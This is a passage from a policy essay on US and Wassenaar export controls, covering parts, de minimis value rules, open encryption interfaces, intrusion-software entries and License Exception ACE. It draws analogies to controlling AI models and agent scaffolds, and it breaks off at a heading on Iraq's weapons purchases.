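The QRS11 dispute was about how a part affects the export status of the product that contains it. Regulators also have to decide when to control the parts of a controlled product, because a foreign air force needs spare parts as well as aircraft. They cannot list every part of a military aircraft, so many entries cover any part "specially designed" for the aircraft.

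In October 2013, a new definition of "specially designed" with objective criteria took effect in section 772.1 of the EAR. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describes it as a "catch and release" test, in which broad criteria first catch a large number of parts and a list of exceptions then releases many of them. The State Department adopted essentially the same test for the ITAR. The test applies only where a list entry uses the phrase "specially designed". If an entry names a part, the exceptions do not apply.

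An item can be caught in two ways. The first is if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function that the entry controls. In BIS's example, the entry covers equipment that sets off explosives electrically. Someone could use a garage door opener to send the signal, but its short range and simple coding don't suit such equipment, so this criterion does not catch it. It would catch a transmitter with a longer range, stronger coding and signals specific to blasting caps.

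The other way is much broader but applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. Any of these qualifies if it is for use in or with a controlled item, whether or not it contributes anything special to that item's performance. A seat cushion for a fighter aircraft would qualify, and a program written for use with a controlled AI model could too.

A part or program caught in either way is still free if it meets any one of six conditions:

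1. The government has already ruled that it belongs under an entry that does not use the phrase, or under no entry at all.
2. It is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar piece of common hardware.
3. It is equivalent to a part used in an ordinary product that is or was in production.
4. Its developer intended it for both controlled and ordinary products.
5. Its developer made it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
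6. Its developer intended it only for ordinary products.

"Ordinary" means that the product is not on any control list or that the EAR control it only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest level of control. A developer cannot rely on the last three conditions without documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans, contracts or patent applications, even if its intentions were innocent.

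The third condition matters most for parts that have become common. The part must have the same function, performance, form and fit as the ordinary one, except that the maker may change its form solely to make it fit. In BIS's example, a civil aircraft in production uses a fuel pump, which a company adapts for a military aircraft. The military aircraft is controlled, so the broad criterion catches the adapted pump. The third condition releases the pump if the company has only reshaped it to fit the available space, but not if the company has also increased the fuel flow.

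The third condition does not depend on why a component was first developed. A component that engineers developed for a weapon decades ago is released from control once the same component is in ordinary products on the market. This is sensible, because there is little point in requiring a licence for something that anyone can take out of a pickup truck. Controls of this kind therefore weaken as a technology spreads. A chip used mostly in commercial products, like the QRS11, would be a good candidate for release if only a general entry for missile parts covered it. But State had ruled specifically on the QRS11, and an exporter cannot use the third condition to overturn such a ruling.

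The missile regime's narrower definition would be easier to evade than the American one. Under it, a part is no longer specially designed for missiles if it has any other function or use, so a manufacturer could add a trivial civil function. To exempt a part, the American definition requires an actual product in production or records from the part's development, but it is much harder to apply. An exporter may have to run the test up to three times, once under the ITAR and twice under the EAR. If none of the exceptions fits, the exporter can ask the government for a release, but the Commerce, Defense and State departments must all agree.

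### The de minimis rule

The EAR's de minimis rule limits the regulations' reach over foreign-made goods with American content. Without such a limit, one American component could bring a European machine under US law wherever its maker sold it. For most destinations, a foreign-made product falls outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up 25 per cent or less of its value. The threshold is 10 per cent for two groups of countries that BIS treats more strictly, including those the United States regards as supporters of terrorism.

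BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* gives the calculation:

American percentage = (value of controlled US content / value of the foreign product) × 100

Both values are normally market prices. An American part counts as controlled content only if it would need a licence to go to the same destination on its own, so one product can have different percentages of controlled content for different countries.

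Suppose a European company makes a navigation unit and sells it for $50,000. The unit contains an American gyroscope worth $6,000, which would need a licence for either of two possible destinations. It also contains an American processor worth $4,000, which would need a licence only for the second, a country with the 10 per cent limit. For the first country, only the gyroscope counts:

$6,000 / $50,000 × 100 = 12 per cent

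This is below 25 per cent, so the unit is outside the EAR. For the second country, both parts count:

$10,000 / $50,000 × 100 = 20 per cent

This is above 10 per cent, so the EAR apply, though the export may still not need a licence.

Now suppose the company builds a more expensive version, priced at $100,000, with the same American parts and better European sensors. The American share for the second country falls to exactly 10 per cent, so the unit is outside the EAR, even though its gyroscope would be just as useful in a missile. The rule depends on how much of a product is American, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the American part is.

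BIS deals with this by removing the limit for selected parts. In 2004 it did so for foreign-made backup instruments containing the QRS11 and for foreign aircraft that carried them. The American chips made up roughly 0.01 per cent of an airliner's value, so any ordinary percentage limit would have exempted the aircraft. The current exceptions no longer mention the QRS11, but they include some foreign-made chip-making machines. The EAR can apply to the export of one of these machines to China if it contains an American integrated circuit of a specified type, however little the circuit cost. BIS has brought back a form of see-through rule for products where a cheap American part lets it control the export of an important machine.

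Value is even harder to use for software. A foreign developer may include its estimate of all future sales in the value of its program, and a higher estimate lowers the American percentage. An AI model's price would also be a poor measure of how much it contributes to an agent.

### Benefits and costs

The security benefit of these rules is hard to measure, because there is little evidence of the missiles they may have prevented. For the QRS11, the controls on chips sold separately are the easiest to justify. A missile maker would want a regular supply of a known component, and could get that far more easily from a distributor than by removing chips from airliners. The see-through rule added much less protection. The government seems to have recognised this, since it was willing to free the aircraft from the rule in 2004.

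The rule's drawbacks were easier to see. Boeing, Goodrich and L-3 paid a combined $22 million, although much of Boeing's penalty reflected its decision to keep exporting after the State Department had told it to stop. A president also had to intervene over two airliners. But the see-through rule is simple to administer. Officials do not have to decide how important a part is or how easily someone could remove it, and an exporter cannot avoid the controls by building a controlled part into a larger product.

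Critics also complain that see-through rules drive foreign manufacturers to avoid American parts. FlightGlobal reported that the Thales Avionics instrument containing the QRS11 was also in several Airbus, Bombardier and Embraer types. A manufacturer that found an equally good gyroscope outside the United States could free its aircraft from American licensing for perhaps a few thousand dollars in redesign per aircraft. The United States would then lose both the sale and its licensing control over the aircraft.

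The QRS11 case supports this complaint only weakly. After 2004, manufacturers were asking to use the chip in more systems, even though a single chip still brought a foreign aircraft under the EAR. But by then most of those aircraft faced only light controls. Manufacturers seem able to tolerate a rule that applies wherever a part goes if they rarely need licences. They have much more reason to switch if the rule can block a sale to a large market such as China and another supplier can provide a comparable part.

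## Encryption software: controlling a product with an empty slot

The missile regime controls a few machines that are sold without an important part. In the 1990s, American officials applied the same idea to software. Companies wanted to export programs that could not encrypt anything themselves but had an interface where a foreign customer could plug in an encryption module. Programmers called this "crypto with a hole", and the government treated such a program much as if the encryption were already inside. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI model sold without a scaffold, since in both cases the missing part is ordinary software that a buyer can write or download.

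### Why an empty slot needed a licence

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, so the key's length matters. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found one in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study of encryption policy that the Defense Department had requested. The machine tried about 830,000 keys a second, so a complete search would have taken

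2⁴⁰ / 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

Each extra bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key could have kept the same machine busy 2¹⁶ times as long, or roughly 2,700 years.

Companies could generally export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys under the EAR. The State Department treated most stronger encryption as a munition under the ITAR, which had also covered the QRS11 chip. According to the Council, officials knew they could not stop the spread of strong encryption, but wanted to delay it because it would make foreign communications harder to read. They also wanted companies to submit their products for review, so that the government could learn about new ones and influence them.

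An open slot threatened both aims. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptographic Applications Programming Interfaces* (1996), officials worried that American programs with a common interface would spread around the world, and that a foreign company would then sell, or somebody would post online, a strong encryption module that fitted all of them. The government therefore generally refused licences for such programs. The ITAR did not mention empty interfaces, but the State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, held that the products had a latent ability to encrypt. Companies mostly accepted this without a challenge, though they disliked following an unwritten rule.

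### Kerberos with its encryption removed

An exporter could avoid the problem by removing the slot along with the encryption. MIT's Kerberos checks the identity of people using a network, and its fourth version used a 56-bit encryption method called DES. *Kerberos 4*, a history of that version, describes how the developers removed the encryption for export. They also removed every call to it, meaning every point where the rest of the program used the encryption routines. The result, nicknamed Bones, ran but encrypted nothing.

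Eric Young, a programmer at Bond University in Australia, put the encryption back. He announced the result in September 1990 in *Here comes eBones (Bones with encryption)*, although its DES routines were not yet compatible with MIT's. American encryption controls did not apply to the new code, because he had written it outside the United States.

Replacing all the missing calls "took a lot of work", a programmer who signed as derek (1996) recalled in *Re: Crippled Notes export encryption*. If MIT had left them in, Young would have had to supply only the DES routines. The cryptographer Matt Blaze declined to publish a file-encryption program with its encryption removed because AT&T's lawyers apparently believed that the rules covered the remaining hooks, according to a message that Young (1995) answered in *Re: NSA and the NCSA/Apache web servers*.

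The developer of a language model cannot remove the slot in this way, because a scaffold needs only the model's text input and output, and a model without those would be useless.

### What makes an interface "open"

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes an open cryptographic interface as a mechanism "designed to allow a customer or other party to insert cryptographic functionality" and to do so "without the intervention, help or assistance" of the manufacturer or its agents.

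The word "designed" matters because a skilled programmer can often find the join between two parts of a finished program and replace one of them. One large company told the National Research Council that it hesitated to build products in separate modules because it feared being refused a licence even if the join was hidden. Under the present wording, a join that the maker never meant others to use should not count. The phrase "or other party" covers companies that sell plug-ins, so a join can count even if the customer could not write a plug-in.

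The customer must also be able to insert something new. An interface that offers a fixed set of encryption methods and key lengths is closed, even if the customer can choose among them.

The condition about the manufacturer's help is the main one separating open interfaces from closed ones. Microsoft designed Windows NT 4 with this condition in mind. It shipped the system worldwide with an interface for encryption modules and a 40-bit module already installed. Other companies could write stronger modules, but they needed Microsoft's digital signature, a code that shows the company has approved a file. Microsoft explained in its documentation for programmers that an interface open to everyone would have made Windows ineligible for export. Requiring signatures allowed Microsoft to export Windows, while the export rules applied to each module separately. The Bureau of Export Administration's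 *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000), from the agency now called BIS, confirms that an interface is closed if it requires a signature or another binding mechanism.

A company that sells access to a closed-weight model could try something similar by accepting only approved scaffolds, but it would turn away many legitimate customers. It could not enforce this rule on weights that people had already downloaded.

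BIS's definition also excludes general-purpose interfaces that have no cryptographic functions of their own. The National Research Council had already recognized in 1996 that such interfaces would be difficult to control. Microsoft's OLE technology, for example, let users add many kinds of modules, including ones that encrypted or compressed files. The government might have been able to suppress interfaces made for encryption, but it could hardly suppress one with so many other uses.

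A rule about AI models that copied this exclusion from the encryption definition would release nearly every language model from control, because text is about as general an interface as software can have. A drafter could instead define the slot as a format made for requesting tools, which many developers now train their models to use. But a scaffold can describe its own format in the prompt, as in Willison's weather example, and a capable model will follow it.

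### Encryption that the manufacturer unlocks

Some products contain complete encryption that does not work until the manufacturer turns it on. BIS calls turning it on "cryptographic activation". A company might sell the same network device everywhere and send a licence key only to customers who are allowed to have the encryption. The manufacturer must provide the activation mechanism and tie it to one copy of the product, or to one customer who has several copies. Examples of such mechanisms include a key based on the device's serial number and a digitally signed certificate.

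In 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration controlled both products with dormant encryption and whatever unlocked them. The rule is now lighter. According to BIS's *Cryptographic Activation*, the main encryption entry does not cover such a product until someone activates the encryption, provided the activation mechanism is secure. If customers can easily unlock the product themselves, the entry applies from the start. BIS notes that an exemption for dormant products existed before 2016, when the entry was reworded without changing its scope.

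A device that already contains strong encryption faces lighter controls than a program that contains none but has an open interface for adding it. The device's manufacturer still decides who gets a key, so the government can control the keys. Once a program with an open interface is sold, its manufacturer has nothing left to withhold, so the government has to act before the sale.

BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* contains the current exception that lets companies export most encryption without individual licences. The exception depends partly on a list of partner countries, which in 2000 consisted of the EU's fifteen members and eight others, including Japan and Australia.

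| Item | What the exporter must do | Who can receive it without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Product with an open cryptographic interface | Ask BIS to classify it, then report sales twice a year | Users located or headquartered in partner countries |
| Product with securely locked encryption | Nothing under the main encryption entry until activation | The entry does not apply, though other export rules can |
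| Key or program that unlocks ordinary encryption | Ask BIS to classify it, and wait 30 days before exporting beyond partner countries | Users in all but a few embargoed countries |
| Most products with fixed, working encryption | Classify it and send BIS a report | Users in all but a few embargoed countries |

An exporter of an open interface can ship to partner countries as soon as it has submitted its request. It needs a licence for every user elsewhere, as BIS's *When a license is required* confirms. A key that unlocks a more sensitive product, such as large-scale network equipment, is subject to the same restrictions as the product. A reviewer at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA is headquartered, sees all classification requests and reports.

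A product with an empty slot for encryption therefore faces stricter licensing than most finished encryption products. BIS can examine the encryption in a finished product, but not a module that the customer has yet to choose. The same reasoning would favour lighter treatment for a complete AI agent that officials can test than for a model that accepts any scaffold.

### From munitions to published code

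In November 1996, President Bill Clinton ordered the transfer of most non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. A rule published on 30 December (Federal Register, 1996) carried out the transfer and created a special category of controls for encryption. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that the government also eased controls on exports to financial institutions and on products with key recovery, which lets officials obtain the keys under legal authority. In 1998 the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products and began to retreat from key recovery.

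After these changes, the Commerce rules still covered programs with an empty slot for encryption. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000), a guide for open-source developers, explains that the list included software "specially designed or modified" for the use of encryption software. A program written to call an encryption library fitted that description even if it contained no encryption. Hecker thought that a program with only general-purpose interfaces would not.

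The Commerce rules also denied encryption the usual exclusion for published software. A programmer needed a licence to post encryption source code online and had almost no chance of getting one, but could export the same code freely in a printed book.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, was already challenging such restrictions in court. He had written a short program called Snuffle, which turns a hash function into an encryption system. Hash functions are commonly used to check that nobody has altered a file, and the government did not treat them as encryption. Snuffle therefore gave an uncontrolled component a controlled ability. The State Department told Bernstein that he would need a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995.

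A federal judge ruled in Bernstein's case that source code is speech, an argument that people now also make about model weights. The judge later ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on that speech, and an appeals panel agreed in May 1999. That September, the appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case before more judges, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place, so Bernstein's victories left no lasting precedent from the higher court. The engineer Philip Karn lost a similar case before another federal judge in 1996. His lawyers had argued that source code on a diskette could not encrypt anything until somebody turned it into a working program, though they admitted that a skilled programmer might need only an hour or so to do that.

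The government announced its largest reform in September 1999 and put it into force in January 2000. Companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most private customers after a technical review. People could also post encryption source code online without a review if they notified the government at the same time and did not charge royalties on products made from it. That October, a new rule (Federal Register, 2000) removed a 30-day wait for exports to the EU and the eight other partner countries. It also extended the exception for encryption to products with open interfaces for the first time, but only for exports to those countries.

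Later changes mostly removed paperwork. The Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) abolished the special exception for key recovery as obsolete. Published encryption source code can now fall outside the EAR, and since 2021 its developers have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard encryption. But BIS warns that a product does not become public merely because it uses or calls published code, so the finished product needs its own assessment. If BIS took the same approach to AI, building a private agent around an open-weight model would not exempt the agent from the EAR.

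### Why the rules loosened

Foreign competition is the best-documented reason for the change in the rules on open interfaces. The EU was creating a free-trade zone for encryption, and the Bureau of Export Administration said the October 2000 rule would keep American exporters from falling behind. The EU's zone explains both the rule's timing and its choice of countries.

Earlier evidence about foreign competition was mixed. The security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but a government study from that January found no foreign-made general-purpose programs with encryption. A determined buyer abroad could get a specialised encryption tool, but not a popular word processor or mail program with encryption built in.

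Costs to American companies had been growing for years. They made about half of their information technology sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many sold one version with weak encryption everywhere, including at home. One major company, which sold its main product in modules for customers to assemble, never found a sensible way to make it exportable with good encryption. The industry therefore had a strong reason to press for change, and the Bureau itself named market demand as a consideration.

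Bernstein's lawsuit explains less about the rules for products with an empty slot. The September 1999 announcement came four months after the appeals ruling, and the government may well have freed published source code partly to avoid another defeat. But it had begun relaxing the wider rules before that ruling, and it kept the licence requirement for exporting open interfaces to most of the world. Officials' silence about the lawsuit doesn't show whether it influenced them, because they had little reason to cite litigation as a motive in public.

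The controls continued even though the missing module was easy to write. Young had restored the encryption in Kerberos by 1990, and the government kept refusing licences for programs with empty slots for years afterwards. Officials controlled the slot because they expected modules to be easy to find, whereas popular American programs were scarce, much as leading AI models are today. Controlling the slot became much harder to justify once foreign companies could offer similar programs with encryption already inside.

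### Did controlling the slot work?

Critics can argue that the policy failed because encryption plug-ins were widely available. Anyone with a book and some skill could write one. The National Research Council also described a legal way around the rules, in which an American company could sell the source code of a product without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which would add the encryption and resell the product. The most important intelligence targets, the major powers, had even less need for American software because they built their own encryption.

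The case for the policy is that it delayed the spread of encryption by years and left a working review process. The Council concluded that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because American products accounted for so much of the market and few foreign companies sold comparable ones. Microsoft, which had good reason to dislike the controls, called them "a very effective deterrent" to strong encryption in mass-market software. Companies still submit open interfaces for review 30 years later, so the government is still achieving the second of its original aims.

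The second reading fits the 1990s better, though nobody can say how many years of delay the policy caused. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where no law stopped them, and the Council thought that a lack of interest in security was probably part of the reason. The policy also made Americans less secure. Those who downloaded Netscape's web browser got weak encryption because foreigners could download the same version, and any foreign partner with weak encryption was an easy target for anyone trying to steal an American company's secrets.

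A similar delay would probably help less with AI agents. The NSA benefited whenever ordinary people and businesses left their messages unencrypted, even if a few sophisticated targets encrypted theirs. But a few sophisticated users may do most of the harm with an agent that can break into networks, and they are the people most able to supply a missing part. Controlling the slot would help against them only if they could not get a comparable model elsewhere.

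## Intrusion software: controlling the delivery tool instead of the payload

In the encryption case, governments controlled a program because of what a buyer might add to it. In 2013 they took nearly the opposite approach to spyware, requiring licences for the systems that create, deliver and direct it but not for the spyware itself. A rule that controlled scaffolds but not models would work in much the same way.

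### The entries of 2013

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two kinds of surveillance product to their dual-use list. The first, equipment for monitoring internet traffic across a whole network, caused little controversy. The second was a group of products connected with "intrusion software". Goodwin (2016) told Congress on behalf of Microsoft, in *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin*, that the members apparently wanted to keep ready-made surveillance systems away from authoritarian governments. Such governments had reportedly used products from companies like FinFisher and Hacking Team to spy on dissidents.

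Intrusion software must meet two conditions. Its developer must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures, such as a sandbox. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that the device carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track their devices.

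Nobody needs a licence under these entries for intrusion software itself. The American versions, which use the same numbering as the Wassenaar list, cover:

- systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software (4A005);
- software for the same purposes (4D004);
- technology for developing intrusion software (4E001.c).

Negotiators explained this choice to Privacy International, a campaign group that favoured controls on surveillance exports. According to the group's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, the negotiators feared that a control on malicious software would stop researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples of it. Anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone could also have become an exporter under such a control.

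Anderson, in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, used leaked catalogues and manuals to work out which products the entries covered:

| Product | What it does | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| FinFisher's FinSpy and Hacking Team's RCS | Spy on the infected device | None |
| FinSpy Agent and RCS Console | Let the operator manage targets and read the results | 4D004 |
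| FinFly Web | Creates fake websites that trick visitors into installing FinSpy | 4D004 |
| FinFly ISP and Network Injector | Insert spyware into files as the target downloads them | 4A005 |
| FinUSB | Infects a computer through its USB port | 4A005 |
| Metasploit | Tests a network's defences by attacking it | None, because it is publicly available |

The delivery tools looked like a good target for controls because few companies could supply them. FinFisher charged at least €1,170 for each device a customer wanted to watch, while Blackshades, a cruder spying program sold openly, cost $40 for unlimited use. FinFisher's customers also needed continuing help. A 2010 contract to install FinFly ISP in Oman included 45 days of paid work by a partner company, two maintenance sessions and a year of updates. Anderson argues that this dependence made illicit resale less likely, because the supplier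 could notice if a system moved or its user changed. Scaffolds, by contrast, are widely available and work without their authors' help.

The technology entry departed from the general approach by covering the knowledge needed to write intrusion software, even though the finished software was not controlled. Security researchers produce and share much of the same knowledge when they study attacks, so this entry became one of their main complaints.

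### The American proposal of May 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to put the entries into American law by requiring a licence to export the new items to any country except Canada. Almost no licence exceptions would apply, apart from some for work on behalf of the US government.

BIS said the entries covered products for penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own network and find weaknesses. It also interpreted the technology entry to include proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Licence applicants would have had to describe their product's functions and, on request, hand over parts of its source code. BIS planned to refuse most licences for products that could exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about.

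BIS expected to soften these rules by granting broad licences to certain kinds of users. It also pointed out that many of the products already faced encryption controls. But those controls allowed most exports without an individual licence, and the new rule would have removed that option.

BIS's proposal went further than the Wassenaar text required. The British version did not affect vulnerability reporting, according to EFF (2015), an American digital rights group, whereas BIS's wording could be read to cover it. Even Privacy International, which supported the 2013 controls, complained in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the American text lacked clear protection for research.

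### The ordinary work it would have caught

Microsoft's testimony gives the most detailed example. A researcher in Switzerland sends the company a tip about a flaw, with code that demonstrates it and a tool for reproducing it. An American employee wants to discuss the details with the researcher and with a Polish colleague who works in Britain. Each conversation could need a licence, which would take 6 to 10 hours to apply for and about 30 days to obtain. The colleague then writes code to test the flaw and a possible repair. Sharing that code with Microsoft's developers could require more licences, depending on their nationalities. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,000 such tips a year, and attackers could have used any of the flaws while the company waited for licences.

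Google had similar worries. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for the company, estimated that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. They thought the rule could apply to emails, bug-tracking systems and some in-person conversations. BIS had said that the rule would not control information about a vulnerability and its causes, but Martin and Willis believed it sometimes could.

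Other objections concerned the definition itself. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) had already argued that many harmless programs change the normal course of other programs. Microsoft's Detours library does so to help developers monitor and repair software. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself by altering the way Windows ran. Bratus and colleagues also warned that the entries would cover tools that automatically generate exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Researchers use these tools to identify which flaws are dangerous enough to repair first.

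Companies had an interest in making the rule sound unworkable, and their licence numbers were only estimates. Some of their examples depended on a broad reading of "specially designed". But BIS had named penetration testing and vulnerability research in its own explanation, so companies had good reason to expect the rule to apply to their security teams.

There was already some evidence of harm abroad. Goodwin told Congress that organisers had cancelled a security conference in Japan because it was difficult to get licences in Wassenaar countries quickly enough. The United States had not yet adopted any rule, so the American proposal was not the only problem.

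### The retreat and the exemptions of 2017

BIS received almost 300 comments, and members of Congress objected too. In a letter that became public in February 2016, the White House supported making intrusion tools available overseas for legitimate security work (Abdollah, 2016, *US to rework arms control rule on exporting hacker tools*). The government abandoned the 2015 text and went back to Wassenaar to change the entries. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who took part in the talks, wrote in The Hill that every other member had already put the 2013 controls into national law.

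One change narrowed the description of the tools. The entries had covered products for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, which could describe many ordinary security programs. Negotiators replaced these words with "command and control", the usual term for directing infected machines remotely. The new wording appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's presentation of list changes up to 2016, although BIS later described it as part of the package published in December 2017.

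The 2017 package also excluded basic software updates and created two exemptions for technology. One covers vulnerability disclosure, which includes reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it and analysing it with them. The other covers cyber incident response, which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both exemptions depend on the purpose of the exchange, so the same technical description of a flaw is exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker for repair, but may be controlled when the researcher sells it to a spyware company.

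Most of the technical discussion in Microsoft's example would now need no licence. But researchers also share techniques before anyone has a specific flaw to fix, and the exemptions fit that work less well. When companies later raised this, BIS replied that much of the information they had in mind was not controlled. It promised guidance instead of changing the definitions.

### License Exception ACE

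The United States finally adopted the entries in an October 2021 rule (Federal Register, 2021). The rule created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows most exports of the listed items without a licence. BIS postponed the rule's effective date to March 2022 and revised ACE that May.

Before considering ACE, an exporter has to check that the item is controlled under these entries at all. Published software is generally outside the EAR, and the exemptions of 2017 remove some technology from control. If an item is still covered, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in effect requires four checks:

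1. **The destination.** ACE is not available for embargoed countries or those the United States regards as supporters of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea.
2. **Whether the recipient is a government.** ACE does not cover government users from the countries in Group D, which BIS treats more cautiously because of concerns about national security, weapons programmes or arms embargoes. "Government" includes people acting for one, and some businesses, such as utilities and airports, in which a government owns at least 25 per cent of the voting shares.
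3. **Where a private recipient is located.** ACE generally excludes private users in two parts of Group D, the countries of national security concern and those under US arms embargoes. China is in both. The exclusion does not apply to vulnerability disclosure, incident response or deemed exports. Intrusion tools can also go to banks, insurers, civilian medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies.
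4. **The intended use.** An exporter loses ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with information or computer systems without their owner's permission. This applies in every country.

Suppose an American company has an unpublished program for directing simulated attacks, which falls under 4D004. It could use ACE as follows:

| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
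|---|---|
| Private security firm in Germany | Yes |
| Private security firm in Israel | Yes |
| Israeli government ministry | Generally no |
| Private software company in China | No, except for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Bank in China | Yes |
| Chinese engineer in the company's American office | Yes, unless the engineer acts for a government |
| Anyone in Iran | No |
| Any buyer known to be planning an unauthorised attack | No |

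The restriction on governments has a narrow exception for a few Group D countries with closer ties to the United States, which in 2021 were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national incident response teams can receive the listed items to deal with attacks or vulnerabilities. Their police and courts can receive digital evidence of certain attacks, such as an attack on a bank.

When ACE does not apply, the exporter can look for another exception or apply for a licence. BIS also closed a loophole in the final version (Federal Register, 2022). An exporter could have added encryption to an intrusion tool and then used the encryption exception, which had no condition on unauthorised attacks. BIS added ACE's condition on intended use to that exception for the relevant tools.

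One company complained that before discussing flaws with researchers, including people who report bugs for a reward, it would have to check whether they worked for a government. BIS kept the requirement because a Group D government could otherwise obtain the tools through someone acting for it.

### What the controls have changed

The United States expected very few licence applications. BIS forecast 170 a year, of which 120 came from earlier shipments under existing entries to countries where ACE would not apply. It had no trade figures for the new entries, so it started from the value of all American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services:

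$55.657 billion × 12.1% ≈ $6.73 billion under licence requirements

$6.73 billion / $40,000 per shipment ≈ 168,000 shipments

168,000 × 0.03% ≈ 50 applications

A further 0.6 per cent, or about 1,010 shipments, would use ACE. BIS did not explain how it arrived at the percentages in the last step, which heavily affect the result. It also estimated that each application would take just under half an hour, for a total cost of $2,520 a year. At Microsoft's earlier estimate of 6 to 10 hours, the same 170 applications would take 1,020 to 1,700 hours. Even so, 170 applications is far below the thousands of licences that Google alone had expected to need in 2015. If the forecast is roughly right, the exemptions and ACE removed most of the burden on legitimate companies.

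The small number of licence applications does not show whether the controls have kept spyware from abusive governments. The cases of Hacking Team and FinFisher suggest that the effect depends on how willing each government is to refuse licences or prosecute companies and their managers. Italy gave Hacking Team a global authorisation but withdrew it in 2016, after leaked files had exposed the company's customers. Hacking Team then needed individual approval for sales outside the EU. In 2023, when FinFisher was already insolvent, prosecutors in Munich charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

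Spyware companies can also move. Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, shifted operations from Cyprus to Greece after Cypriot police began investigating a surveillance van in 2019. The EU's dual-use list applies in both countries, so Intellexa still needed a license to export Predator from Greece. The Greek government could have refused, but it later acknowledged that it had licensed an export to Madagascar.

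The United States has also acted against particular companies, adding the Israeli spyware company NSO Group to the Entity List in 2021 and Intellexa companies in 2023. Listing a company does not require BIS to describe its spyware.

### Europe's control on unlisted surveillance items

The EU kept the Wassenaar entries and added a control for surveillance products that fit none of them. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821 applies to items "specially designed" to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. This control supplements the EU's general catch-all for weapons and military uses.

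An exporter needs a licence for such an item if the authorities tell the exporter that it is or may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. As with the general catch-all, exporters who learn of such a use must report it, and member states may also require a licence from exporters who only suspect it.

Article 5 is also meant to limit differences between countries. A member state that imposes a licence requirement generally informs the others and the Commission. If all member states agree that essentially identical transactions need a licence, the Commission publishes the requirement in the EU's Official Journal. Publication could make it harder for a company to find a more lenient authority, but one reluctant government can prevent it.

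Article 5 can cover a new surveillance product that is not yet on a control list. Its weakness for AI is that the product must be specially designed for covert surveillance. An agent that a company builds to find dissidents by searching intercepted messages could qualify. The general-purpose model inside it probably would not, because its developer did not design it for that purpose, even though the model does most of the searching.

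### Controlling a tool by its function

Export lists usually describe what an item can do, so that officials don't have to judge anyone's intentions. *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) argues that this approach fails for software. A centrifuge rotor of a certain size and strength has few uses, but attackers and defenders use the same techniques to get past a computer's protections. Penetration testers, for example, check a system's security by trying to break into it.

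Bratus and colleagues proposed to control "exfiltration software" instead, which mainly meant programs designed to send out other people's data without informed permission. This definition would fit spyware better and would not cover Detours or BlackICE. But it would also miss a tool that destroys data without sending any out, and officials usually cannot tell from examining a program whether permission was given. ACE deals with permission in its condition on intended use, which is probably better because an exporter can ask whose systems the customer plans to test.

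The same problem would arise with AI agents, including under China's draft export list, which names agent technology separately from models. 4D004 could well cover a scaffold that a company built specially to direct intrusion software on other people's machines and kept private. A general scaffold such as *mini-swe-agent* would fall outside the entry, both because its developers did not design it for intrusion and because they have published it. With a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, the general scaffold might be nearly as effective as the specialized one. A definition broad enough to include it would also cover the programming agents that companies use to find and repair flaws in their own software.

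Exceptions for trusted users and defensive purposes can reduce that damage, but they require checks on customers. They suit closed-weight models better than open-weight ones. ACE depends on what the exporter knows at the time of export, and a developer that releases weights learns little afterwards. A developer that sells access can keep checking, for example by asking for proof that a network's owner has agreed to a test.

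## Iraq's weapons purchases and the rise of catch-all controls

License Exception ACE depends partly on what an exporter knows about its customer's plans. Catch-all controls apply a similar test to almost everything a country exports, including pumps and steel pipes. Many catch-all controls date from the early 1990s, when governments were learning how Iraq had used ordinary industrial goods to build up its arsenal.

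### A chemical for ballpoint pens

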